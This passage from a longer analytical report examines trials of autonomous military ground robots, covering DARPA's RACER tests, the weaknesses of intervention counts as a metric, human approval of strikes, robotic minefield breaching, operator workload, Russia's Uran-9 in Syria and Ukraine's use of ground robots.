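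Another approach is to make the software more careful where it lacks experience. *RACER* (2024), which describes a learning method that happens to share the programme's name, tested this idea on a one-tenth-scale car driving between GPS checkpoints. The car learned to drive fast while largely avoiding failures during training. The result is encouraging, but a few crashes are acceptable for a small car and not for a 12-ton vehicle.

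### The RACER experiments

DARPA held eight experiments, the first in March 2022. European Security & Defence reports that they were about six months apart in the early years. Detailed figures appear to be public for only three.

| Experiment | Place | Runs | Top speed | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, March 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | More than 40, each about 3 km | 32 km/h | About 130 km, calculated from the runs |
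| Third, March 2023 | Fort Irwin, California | More than 55, each about 6 to 18 km | 40 km/h | 396 km |
| Fourth, late 2023 | Texas | About 30, each 5 to 16 km | 48 km/h | About 240 km |

Army Technology reports that the first experiment used six desert courses with rocks and bushes. The second, at Camp Roberts in California in September 2022, added steeper hills and slippery surfaces.

The third test included the programme's first runs with nobody aboard, with a safety operator watching from a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports that a fleet of 12 buggies covered the 396 km in 24.6 hours on the course, an average of 16 km/h. This is well below the 28 km/h Young gives for a tank, although the hours may include stops. The average is a better guide than the top speed to whether the buggies could keep up with a tank, because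 it includes time lost at bushes and ditches.

In Texas the vehicles drove by day and at night in an area of about 39 square kilometres, with trees, slopes, obstructed ditches and creek crossings. Overt Defense's *DARPA’s RACER Program Successfully Demonstrates Off-Road Capabilities for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes DARPA's claim of "over 150 autonomous, unoccupied miles", while Army Technology gives nearly 150. The teams had already been to Fort Irwin twice, but the Texas ground was new to the programme. Young said that the teams never received data from the test courses, and that for the experiment after the third they would get none from the location at all. The Texas drives are therefore the best public evidence that the software could handle unfamiliar terrain.

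DARPA also brought a 12-ton tracked vehicle to Texas. It is much closer in size to a robotic combat vehicle than the two-ton buggies are. A caption in DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes it as following a route for mobility testing. Following a route is easier than choosing one through unfamiliar ground, so the buggies' results may not apply to the heavier vehicle.

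For the second phase, which began with the Texas experiment, DARPA required the teams to reach twice the first phase's target speeds. It doesn't appear to have published speeds from the fifth experiment onwards that would show whether they succeeded.

### What an intervention count can hide

DARPA planned from the start to examine how much help the vehicles needed from people. Shephard's *DARPA UGV programme aims to match crewed vehicle speeds* reported that the first experiment would evaluate both speed and human interactions. After the third experiment, Young said the teams had driven faster while "reducing any interaction with the vehicle". He gave no numbers, and no intervention rate for any RACER experiment appears to be public.

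Such a rate would be very useful for planning a scouting mission. If a robot needed help at random, on average once every 10 km, it would have about a 30% chance of driving 12 km without help and about a 9% chance of completing the round trip without help.

The intervention rate also depends on the safety operator. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* defines an intervention as a manual manoeuvre, such as a quick stop or swerve, that the operator has to make because the software has decided badly or dangerously. An operator who brakes early will record more interventions than one who waits, and nobody will learn whether the vehicle would have avoided the obstacle by itself. Waiting longer, however, increases the risk of a collision.

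Moving the operator out of the vehicle can also change the number of interventions. A person in a chase vehicle can't feel the buggy's wheels slip and may lose sight of it behind vegetation, so they might miss problems that someone aboard would catch. They might also step in sooner because they see less. DARPA reported less interaction at the experiment where it first ran the vehicles with no one aboard, so moving the operator may explain part of the drop.

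A robot can also keep its intervention count low by creeping past every bush, but it will then be too slow to be useful beside a tank. The 2023 paper therefore also measured the time to finish the course and the number of false ditches. In one of its comparisons, five results had no interventions and two had one, which is too small a difference to rank the methods by interventions alone.

Familiar courses also make test results look better, because developers can adjust the software to obstacles they have met before, even without meaning to. In the 2023 study, the vehicle drove one course in both directions, which changed how it approached each ditch and crest. The soil and vegetation were the same, so this was only a partial check.

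Interventions may also cluster in a few places. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020), a mail-delivery vehicle on a university campus needed a safety driver's help every 380 m on average, and each intervention covered about 23 m. The researchers mapped the interventions to look for patterns.

The delivery vehicle's results could also be reported as a flattering percentage, because a person drove only about 6% of the distance. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) calculates autonomy from time, counting six seconds of human driving for each intervention, so ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90%. Six seconds may be enough to bring a road car back to the centre of its lane, but righting an overturned robot would take far more than a minute. If each intervention took even one minute, the same drive would score zero.

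A more informative report would list the location, speed and cause of every intervention, and where the operator was sitting. Testers could then replay each one in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. DARPA paid two companies to develop off-road simulators under RACER, so at least some of the tools exist. The vehicles would also need to drive far enough for a low intervention rate to be meaningful.

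### Soldiers try the vehicles, autumn 2025

By October 2025, Army engineers were using the heavy RACER vehicle in a minefield-breaching demonstration. The next month, the reconnaissance squadron of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies at Fort Irwin while playing the enemy in a mock battle. Soldiers gave the buggies long-range scouting tasks, which they carried out with surveillance equipment. According to DARPA's closing account, published in January 2026, the soldiers had never had this capability before.

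Young said that robots could replace human scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. He gave this as an illustration, and DARPA does not report how far the vehicles went in the trial, how often soldiers had to help them or what they found. Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros called RACER "a great system" that was working very well for what the soldiers needed. The trial took place at Fort Irwin, where the programme had also held its first and third experiments, so it provides little evidence of how the vehicles would scout in a European forest.

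At Fort Carson, operators needed the radio link to steer. A self-driving scout 12 km away can keep moving without a link, but it would still need one to report quickly. If it had to drive back to deliver its report, the trip would take 45 minutes at the 16 km/h average from 2023, and the enemy might have moved by then.

DARPA also says the software does not rely on GPS or on routes mapped in advance. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes soldiers directing such vehicles by assigning a GPS location. Both can be true if the coordinates only mark a destination and the vehicle finds its own way there. Without satellite signals, though, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position can add up. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put it 120 m off after 12 km, perhaps on the wrong side of a hill.

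According to Young, adapting the software to a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. That would be a big improvement, but an advancing unit can reach different terrain within hours, and DARPA does not report how well the vehicles drive before retraining. The account also claims that vehicles in the final tests crossed complex terrain without human intervention, but gives no distance. It ends with a pitch to private equity firms, which is a good reason to want the figures before relying on the claim.

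### Four vehicles at Fort Knox, October 2026

Testing continued after DARPA's closing account. On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets together at the St. Vith Range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, while about two dozen military and government visitors watched. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's post about the test, and OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* summarises an Army article published a week later.

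OKdiario reports that US European Command asked for the test because it wanted to send robots beyond its own front line, while Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. The organisers chose Fort Knox as a stand-in for European terrain. Until then the team had tested separate parts of the system at companies' sites. The Army called this the first complete test, from satellite image to vehicles on the ground.

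It began with a simulated threat warning and satellite imagery. An operator assigned the mission to the four vehicles. Operators could set a route by marking a grid over a passable corridor. The vehicles then used their own sensors to assess the terrain.

One vehicle went ahead along a track while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. It and two of the others each carried a drone in a closed box. The Army's photo captions identify these drones as single-use attack drones made by Anduril, and the vehicles carrying them as Overland AI's. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS* says the box was the target, which is probably a misunderstanding.

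While the lead vehicle waited, two others moved up the track to cover it. Each time the robot's sensors detected something, the system sent a person a cropped image of it. After the operator approved the attack, a simulated rocket hit a target on a hill about 275 m away. The fourth vehicle then came out of cover and moved over the ridge to assess the result.

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that the vehicles' movement and detection were autonomous. He said the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Operators in a separate room watched the vehicles' movements and communications. The public accounts don't cover what the vehicles would have done if they had lost contact with that room after the operator approved the shot.

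According to Tom's Hardware, the testers considered the vehicles ready for deployment. One public demonstration is weak evidence for that, and OKdiario notes that nobody has published the hits, misses or response times. Tom's Hardware also says the vehicles drive off road at least as fast as a person could, which OKdiario says is the programme's minimum goal.

### What had already shaped the decision

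Earlier choices limited what the operator could see in the cropped image. The satellite warning directed the search to one area, and the corridor determined which slopes the lead vehicle's sensors could reach. If the vehicle had taken a corridor on the other side of the hill, its sensors might have detected a different target, or a civilian car parked behind the first target.

Where the lead vehicle stopped then determined what the person could see. If it stops as soon as the software detects something, the person sees the object only from far away and from one side. Driving another 50 m might show markings that identify a friendly vehicle, but it could also expose the robot. At Fort Knox, the software at least partly determined how this trade-off was settled, because the vehicle stopped by itself to wait for orders.

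The software also determined what was reported. Gregory said the operator had full control over how to act on what the robots saw. As with the ATLAS list, that control did not extend to anything the software had missed. Cropping removes more information. A tight picture of an armoured vehicle could leave out an ambulance beside it, and even a careful operator would have no reason to suspect it was there. The operator may also feel pressure to approve quickly if the vehicles providing cover have already moved into the open.

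A better display would show the cropped image beside the full camera view, along with the time it was taken and a map of the ground the sensors had not covered. It would also let the operator request another view. The equipment for this was already at Fort Knox, since the Army said the drones could approach and observe as well as attack. The fourth vehicle moved up after the shot to assess the result. If the operator had sent it forward before the shot, what it found could have changed the decision.

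DARPA planned another test in December 2026 to get soldiers' opinions, but no results appear to be public. The testers could also place a civilian vehicle just outside some of the cropped images and record how often the soldiers ask for a wider view before approving the shot.

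## Payload trials of 2026: minefield breaching and robots carried on a Bradley

Two years after the heavy RACER vehicle first followed a route in Texas, Army engineers used it to tow a trailer of explosives. They were practising breaching, or opening a lane through mines, wire and ditches so that other troops can pass. In 2026 the Army tried the same job with driverless pickup trucks. It also tried much smaller robots that ride on the outside of a Bradley.

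### Why breaching goes to robots

According to Sampson (2026), in *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers*, the US Army assumes in its planning that it could lose half of the forces assigned to a deliberate breach. The risk is high because the enemy chose where to put the mines, can watch them and has probably already aimed weapons at them, and the engineers have to stop in front of the mines to work.

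Breaching is also simpler for a robot than scouting, because the vehicle drives a short route that people have planned, launches an explosive charge over the mines and detonates it, without needing to find or identify an enemy. But a robot that breaks down in the lane can block it for everyone behind. A tank could probably push a pickup truck aside, but a 12-ton vehicle with a trailer would be much harder to move.

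The usual charge is a line charge, a long string of explosives that a rocket drags across the minefield. The American M58 is about 107 m long and contains roughly 790 kg of explosive. After it lands, the crew detonates it with an electrical signal. If that fails, engineers may have to walk up to the charge and set it off by hand, which exposes them to the danger the robot was supposed to keep them away from.

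In a crewed breach, the commander normally orders the launch once other troops are firing on the enemy and smoke hides the lane. The same person should decide when the vehicle is a robot, though what they can see will be different. If the vehicle has stopped 10 degrees off its heading, the far end of the charge will land at least 18 m to one side, perhaps beside friendly infantry. The commander therefore needs to know where the vehicle is pointing and that the area is clear, and should confirm both again before the detonation. The U.S. Department of Defense guide's advice that approvals should expire is useful here, because soldiers may have moved up while the vehicle was out of contact.

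Two first-hand accounts of robot breaching do not identify who authorises the charge: Roaten's *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*, on the rehearsals at Fort Hood, and Allums's (2026) *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, on the trials at Fort Bragg. Sampson describes a simpler method, used in June 2026 by engineers of the Oregon Army National Guard. They flew a heavy-lift drone carrying a Bangalore torpedo, an explosive-filled tube, to a wire obstacle in gusts of 40 km/h, then took cover and detonated the torpedo themselves. A drone avoids the mines altogether, but it carries far less explosive than a line charge contains.

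### Fort Hood, October 2025

Soldiers of the 36th Engineer Brigade began rehearsing at Fort Hood on 1 October 2025 for a demonstration at the end of the month. The heavy RACER vehicle towed an M58 on a trailer for the first time. Stuart Young, who ran RACER for DARPA, told Roaten that the team had to adjust the vehicle's controls so that it wouldn't flip itself or the trailer.

The soldiers could let the vehicle drive between waypoints or steer it themselves with an Xbox-style controller. Corporal Lameka Bird, who directed it back to base after one rehearsal, said contractors took about an hour to explain the basics of the interface, and compared operating it to playing a video game. She was already certified to drive the Army's crewed breaching vehicle, so she was learning new controls rather than how to breach.

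A trailer also makes a lost link harder to handle. A robot that retraces its path to recover the signal has to reverse, and a reversing trailer tends to swing sideways and fold against the vehicle. Stopping would be safer for the vehicle, but it would leave several hundred kilograms of explosives in view of the enemy.

Roaten's account is good evidence that ordinary engineers could operate the vehicle, but not that the vehicle opened a lane, because the account predates the demonstration by weeks.

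### The breaching contracts of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Army chose four companies for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability programme. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* names them as Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI. One Military Times report dates the selection to July, but another puts Forterra's in August.

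The Army wants prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles while the enemy watches and shoots at them. They would operate under "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control", so the operator couldn't see the vehicle directly and would have to judge its heading and the ground around it from its sensors. The Army plans an assessment in early 2027.

Forterra's entry is a Ford F-250 pickup called the Mobile Autonomous Uncrewed Lanemaker, or MAUL. It can drive itself or follow an operator's commands, and Military Times describes it detonating a line charge and then driving through the area. Driving through is a sensible but incomplete check, because a pickup is about 2 m wide and an Abrams about 3.7 m, so the tank's tracks will cross a lot of ground that the truck's wheels never touched.

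The check matters because missing even a small share of the mines can make a lane unsafe. If a lane contains 20 mines and the charge has a 95% chance of removing each one, the chance that it removes them all is only 36%. The assessment should therefore count the mines left behind, as well as the time taken and the vehicles lost. None of the published aims includes a figure for mines left behind.

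### Sandhills, August 2026

The Army's engineers have been working on minefield breaching since late 2022 through the Sandhills Project, run by the 20th Engineer Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The project's first version produced a robot based on a Polaris utility vehicle, which went to Ukraine. Corey Wilkens, the brigade's senior enlisted soldier, said in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that the robot had no defence against drones and that the engineers came back convinced it needed one.

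Sandhills 2.0 uses four Ford F-250 trucks running Forterra's software. *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that an event in June 2026 focused on securing the data links between the machines and the soldiers. The main trials ran from 17 to 28 August. Soldiers drew digital routes and sent the trucks along them to carry out the breach. One truck positioned a line charge filled with explosive slurry, and an Axios reporter saw and felt it explode (*At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026).

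Bumblebee drones, launched from a container, supported the trucks. Biesecker's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan on Recent Army Sandhills Autonomous* describes them as tools for reconnaissance and for suppressing enemy defences. A team from the company Safe Pro AI also ran software that searched aerial pictures for hidden mines.

Like any target-recognition system, mine-detection software raises false alarms. A false alarm wastes a charge or sends the unit on a detour, but a missed mine can destroy a vehicle, so engineers would want the software to be more sensitive than a gunner would want a target-recognition system to be. The Army later gave Safe Pro a $2.5 million contract to put the software on another drone and test how it could protect Abrams tanks and their crews, according to Defense Daily's *Safe Pro To Integrate Automatic Mine Detection Software On Anduril UAS*.

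Allums calls the obstacle clearing successful, and Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, called the result a "fight-tonight" capability. Neither gives the number of attempts, the width of the lanes or how often a soldier had to take over. Biesecker reports that the engineers planned further assessments, then a combined-arms exercise at the National Training Center in the autumn. That exercise would be a much harder test than a demonstration for visitors on a range if the opposing force could jam links and attack trucks.

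### One turret with several labels

Two Military Times reports on the trials differ on how much a person controlled the gun that defended the trucks. In one, a counter-drone turret had a "human-authorized effector" (the effector is the part that does the damage). In the other, drones attacked a driverless truck while it was detecting and clearing mines, and the truck destroyed the drones with an "automated turret".

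Both reports almost certainly describe the same type of turret. They cover the same trials and F-250s with Forterra's software. Roaten reports that two of the four trucks carried a shotgun turret called Edda, made by the company 9 Mothers, and Biesecker describes the trials as the first use of any counter-drone system in Sandhills. An Army photo caption that names Edda also uses the phrase "human-authorized effector". But because two trucks carried Edda, the reports may describe two separate turrets, or different runs with the same one.

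The labels vary even more across other accounts. Defense Daily's *Army Begins Assessing Counter-Drone Technology To Aid Countermine Efforts* calls Edda semi-autonomous, while Biesecker calls it autonomous. The labels could all be accurate if they describe different functions. The turret detects drones by sound and sight, then tracks and aims at one automatically, but a person authorises the gun to fire.

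None of these accounts identifies the person who approved the shots. They also don't specify whether that person approved each shot or switched the gun on in advance for a certain time or direction. Under the U.S. Department of Defense guide, either would count as a human in the loop.

The short time available makes approval in advance more likely, at least against fast drones. 9 Mothers' *Edda / AI POINT DEFENSE* gives the turret's range as 10 to 100 m, a distance that a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses in just over three seconds. If the turret starts tracking the drone further out, a person could be ready to approve the shot as it comes within range, but three drones arriving together would leave about one second for each. Allums reports that the truck locked onto drones and shot them down "within seconds", which is consistent with approval either in advance or shot by shot. American policy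 treats some defensive weapons more leniently partly because of such short times.

Even with approval in advance, telling friendly drones from attackers is a hard problem. Friendly drones were also flying at Sandhills, and a turret that finds drones by sound and sight needs some way to tell a Bumblebee from an attacker. Shotgun pellets can also hurt soldiers nearby. A useful trial would send friendly drones past the turret without warning its operator and count how many it shot at.

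It is also unclear whether one truck both cleared mines and fought off drones. Military Times describes one truck doing both, and a photo caption in Axios mentions a truck with equipment for both. But the Axios reporter saw the line charge and the turret on different trucks, and Allums also describes the two separately. If one truck has to guard another from 50 m away, its gun reaches only 50 m beyond the truck it is guarding. A drone approaching from the far side at 100 km/h would cover that distance in less than two seconds.

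The Axios reporter saw the turret hit two flying targets, but none of the accounts gives the number of misses or describes how the targets flew.

### Five robots on a Bradley

That same August, a Bradley of the 1st Cavalry Division carried five FireAnts, four-wheeled robots made by Swarmbotics AI, into the exercise Pegasus Charge 3. According to InternetUA's *У США продемонстрували БМП Bradley з п'ятьма НРК FireAnt* (2026), a FireAnt can run for up to 12 hours and has a range of up to 24 km. It can carry a camera, a radio relay or a jammer, and one version has an explosive charge for destroying armoured vehicles.

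The company published a video of the five robots fixed to racks along the Bradley's sides. Infobae reports that nobody had disclosed how the soldiers used the robots in the exercise, or whether the Bradley could release them directly. InternetUA says it was unclear whether the Bradley's crew controlled them. El Español describes the Bradley as able to release and coordinate the robots, but the published facts do not confirm this. There is no public evidence that these five robots attacked anything.

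*Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones Is A Sign* (Trevithick, 2026) uses the more careful word "lugging", which matches what the pictures show. The five robots were payloads in the sense that the vehicle carried them, but the available details don't establish whether they were also a working part of its crew's equipment.

If soldiers have to climb out and lift five 27 kg robots off the racks, they must do it either well behind the front or under fire. A powered release would keep them under armour, although someone would still have to reload the robots afterwards. External racks also expose the robots to bullets and branches, and crews would need to know what happens if a fragment hits a robot carrying explosives.

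The Bradley's commander, infantry riding in the back or an operator in another vehicle could control the robots. Controlling them would add to the commander's already busy job. Using an operator in another vehicle would require the fewest changes to the Bradley, which would only deliver the robots. But if that operator lost the link to the robots, the Bradley's crew, who would be closest to them, might have no way to stop them.

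Some bigger claims come from an earlier evaluation, in which a squad-sized unit of the same division operated ten FireAnts, according to El Español, citing The War Zone. An American infantry squad has nine soldiers, so this could mean anything from one person directing all ten robots to about one robot per soldier. InternetUA reports that the company's work with the division is meant to develop ways of using hundreds of robots.

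### Laying sensors in Morocco

In October 2026 the Army tested a FireAnt in a less dangerous job, carrying six small drone-detection sensors in Tan-Tan, Morocco. The robot held three sensors on each of two sloping sets of rails. *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors In U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the sensors sliding off and coming to rest on three small legs. It is unclear how they detect drones, but they might pick up motor noise or radio signals.

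Laying sensors is a good early job for an autonomous robot because most mistakes do little harm. A sensor left in a ditch may detect very little, but it is unlikely to hurt anybody. The robot needs to record where it left each sensor. If several sensors work together to locate a drone, errors in their recorded positions will make the drone's calculated position wrong too, and the unit may send a gun or an interceptor to the wrong place. Soldiers would also want the robot to check that each sensor is upright and transmitting before it drives away.

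The Army described the systems as semi-autonomous and wanted to see whether they could work independently on rough ground while an opponent interfered with radio signals. It did not say in its release who controlled the FireAnt, how much the robot did by itself or whether it met that aim. The site was chosen partly for its open radio spectrum and uncongested airspace, which make experiments easier but do not reproduce the crowded network that caused trouble in Louisiana in 2021.

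### How one person directs many robots

A person cannot steer five robots at once, so a supervisor has to give them goals and let them work out the driving. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system from a DARPA competition for searching tunnels and caves. The rules allowed only one person on each team to interact with its robots. This supervisor had a shared map showing each robot's position, goal and planned path, and could send a robot to a chosen point, call it home or order an emergency stop. Otherwise, the robots chose where to explore.

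The robots avoided duplicating work by sharing their maps and the places they were considering going next. Sending one robot's complete map every ten seconds would have taken about 360 megabytes over an hour, so each robot sent only the newly mapped parts. The robots also dropped radio beacons to extend the network. When a robot recognised an object the team was looking for, it sent a picture to the supervisor, who could correct the label or location before submitting the find for points.

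Much of this would carry over to a group of scouts. But the robots could also explore beyond network range, where an emergency stop could not reach them. In the competition, the team lost only points or equipment if it got a label wrong or lost a robot, so the competition would be a poor basis for letting armed robots go out of contact.

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

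Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can run for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator has time to attend to four others, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. If on rougher ground the robot can run for only 20 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 20 + 1 = 2. Five robots from a Bradley could therefore be manageable on a track but far too many for one operator in a wood.

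The estimate is an upper limit, because an operator with five robots in the first example has no spare time. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to find the next robot on the map and remember what it was doing. If that takes five seconds, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls from five to four.

### Testing the estimate

The formula correctly predicts a low fan-out in the Army's trials, but it still overestimates how many robots one operator can control. A robot under continuous remote control has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out should be about one, yet each robot at Fort Carson needed two soldiers. The formula also omits the radio nets and reporting that caused problems for the 2024 platoon, although both take up an operator's time.

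The Army's 13-soldier simulation cannot test the formula because a whole team shared the robots and nobody measured how many robots one soldier could supervise alone.

In the final trials of DARPA's OFFSET programme in 2021, one commander directed more than 100 small air and ground robots. The commander gave orders to groups, so had to divide attention among the groups and their problems rather than among individual machines. Although this appears to break the formula, fan-out can still be useful if "robot" means "group", as long as the robots in a group can sort out most of their own difficulties. This works best when a unit can tolerate losing some robots, as a commander with 100 cheap drones can. A platoon with two expensive combat vehicles can't ignore one that gets stuck.

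There are no public figures for how long a FireAnt robot works before it needs help, or for how long the help takes. Andrei Serbin Pont, an analyst interviewed by Infobae, expects one controller to supervise a group, with a human remaining in the loop. The Army could test this by recording both times for each robot, then repeating the measurements while the operator also answers a busy radio.

### When several robots need help at once

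Fan-out assumes that the robots take turns. In the first example, each one needs attention just as the operator finishes with another, which would rarely happen on real ground. If the times instead vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 19 seconds before the operator gets to a robot, with about one of the five waiting at any moment. With three robots, the average wait falls to about 7 seconds.

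Even that is optimistic, because it treats the robots' problems as unrelated. Robots from one Bradley run the same software, cross the same ground and probably use the same radio network. A jammer could cut off all five at once, and an ambush could hit several within seconds. If all five need 15 seconds of help at the same time, the last one waits a full minute, however good the averages were until then.

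Requests to fire are even less suited to a queue, because the scene can change while they wait and an operator with four more requests pending has a strong reason to approve the first one quickly. These requests should expire, as approvals should, so that a delayed request does not lead to a shot.

A single stop command for the whole group would let the operator halt five robots as quickly as one. The robots could also slow down when their operator is busy, and the display could show the most urgent problem first. The unit may lose all five robots if they stop under fire, though, so crews would need to practise deciding when to accept that risk. A second operator who can take over half of the group would address the problem directly, but would reduce the saving in soldiers that made the group attractive.

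Testers should therefore decide how many robots to put in a group by how well the operator copes in the worst few minutes. They could let an operator settle into a routine with five robots, then jam three of them while a fourth sends a request to fire, and measure how long each robot waits for a response and what the operator approves. A crew that can handle only three robots under those conditions is probably safer with three, even if it could run eight when little is going wrong.

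### Ajax and Hector

A British plan defines more clearly who would control the robot, but less hardware exists so far. In 2026 General Dynamics Land Systems-UK and ARX Robotics UK announced that they would work to link Ajax, the British Army's new tracked reconnaissance vehicle, with a ground robot called Hector. РБК-Украина's *Броня плюс роботы*, which reports the companies' joint statement, explains that the Ajax crew would assign the robot's tasks, monitor it and use it from inside the vehicle during reconnaissance, guard duty or combat. The link would use an open British standard for vehicle electronics, which should make it easier to add other robots later.

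The statement describes a collaboration between two companies, and the report of it mentions no army order or trial. David Roberts, who heads ARX Robotics UK, expects the pairing to extend the reach of crewed vehicles and expose fewer soldiers to danger. The companies also plan to work out how to build the robots in Britain.

General Dynamics UK had earlier described a plan to control a six-wheeled robot and a drone from the Ajax commander's existing station during an army experiment in March 2020. That arrangement needs no extra screen, but the commander is already responsible for the vehicle, the route and the radio. Gunners in the older American simulation found fewer targets while handling a robot, which is a good reason to measure how well the commander still does those jobs.

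ARX has more experience with another of its robots, the tracked Gereon. The British Army took two to Kenya and connected them to ASGARD, its digital targeting network, so that they could watch routes ahead of the troops. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* relays ARX's claim that this made finding a target, deciding and acting ten times faster. The claim doesn't include the baseline time or the number of trials. It would also help to know which part became faster, because sending a picture in one second instead of ten doesn't reduce safety, but giving a person less time to look at it could.

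## Ground robots in combat: Syria and Ukraine

Unlike the robots in these trials, Russia's Uran-9 reportedly faced a real enemy, in Syria in 2018. Ukraine now sends ground robots on about a thousand missions a day. The Uran-9 has a similar purpose to the American robotic combat vehicle, whereas the Ukrainian robots mostly carry supplies.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm gun, machine guns and anti-tank missiles. Its designers intended an operator to control it from up to 3 km away. In April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how it had performed in Syria. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* publicised his findings. Among low buildings, operators could reliably control the robot from an average of only 300 to 500 m.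 They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that a control vehicle 300 m from its robot is likely to come under fire itself. The Fort Carson crews had controlled their robots from 1 to 2 km away, though on flat ground.

The sensors and weapons also had problems. The gun had six firing delays and one complete failure, and the robot had to stop to fire because its weapons and sights were not stabilised. Its cameras could not identify targets more than 2 km away. A translation of the report's text by the blog btvtinfo (2019) also lists eight faults in the missile launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. The track rollers and springs were unreliable too.

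Anisimov worked for the ministry buying the robot and had no obvious reason to invent failures. But his findings reached most readers through blogs, and *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) added "if true" when analysing them. SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria* was more sceptical, because observers had heard nothing of the Uran-9 fighting in Syria and Russia would normally have publicised it to win exports. A deputy defence minister had confirmed the tests, but it is unclear how much fighting they involved.

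An unnamed industry source gave a much more positive account in a Jane's report, which Asymmetric Dialogue's *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018) reproduces. The source claimed "high performance" in Syria, but also said that the Uran-9's range, response time and data bandwidth were being improved. These improvements address the weaknesses Anisimov described, which makes Anisimov's account more believable.

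His figures still aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because the published accounts don't include the number of robots or the hours they drove. Nineteen losses of control would be about one an hour over 20 hours of driving, but about one every ten and a half hours over 200.

Anisimov concluded that such robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, except in limited roles such as attacking fixed positions, with repair crews close by. Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019. Kohanets reports in *From Hype to Humiliation* that it has not fought in Ukraine, although this comes from a Ukrainian outlet relaying Defence Blog. Bendett told Breaking Defense in *Inside Russia's Robot Army* (2021) that a person was still driving the robot in all the public test data, though promoters often said it could find its own way to a target.

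### What the robots do in Ukraine

Small drones now watch and attack almost anything that moves near the Ukrainian front, so trucks can no longer safely reach many positions. Ground robots make the last part of the trip instead. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, using data from DELTA, the army's battlefield management software. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October.

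The growth is probably real, but the counts are of little use for judging reliability. Units earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have no reason to record failures.

Combat makes up about 2% of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95% of the tasks are supply or evacuation, and that the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

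Evacuation is a newer use of ground robots. In February 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that six months earlier robots had evacuated the wounded only in isolated cases, according to *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month* (Hubina, 2026). The 3rd Assault Brigade now says that robots do all its battlefield evacuations, but *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) puts robots' share of all medical evacuations nationally at no more than 0.3%. The two figures may count different journeys, since the brigade's covers only the trip out of danger, while the national one may include every later transfer between hospitals.

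Rescue by robot can be slow. In March 2026, commanders sent a robot to rescue a soldier near Pokrovsk because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 km each way, and the trip took 12 hours. A drone hit the robot and its link failed briefly, but the soldier survived. A platoon commander told the Associated Press that some wounded soldiers refuse to ride on the robots, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*.

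The American company Forterra claims 88 casualty evacuation missions in Ukraine. The figure comes from a company spokesperson quoted by Military Times, without dates, losses or a breakdown of remote and autonomous driving. It is therefore a claim about use, and weak evidence that the company's driving software works well.

Robots also lay and clear mines, and some carry explosives into enemy positions. A few fire weapons. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a remotely controlled machine-gun robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days with no soldiers there. It still needed people to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all.

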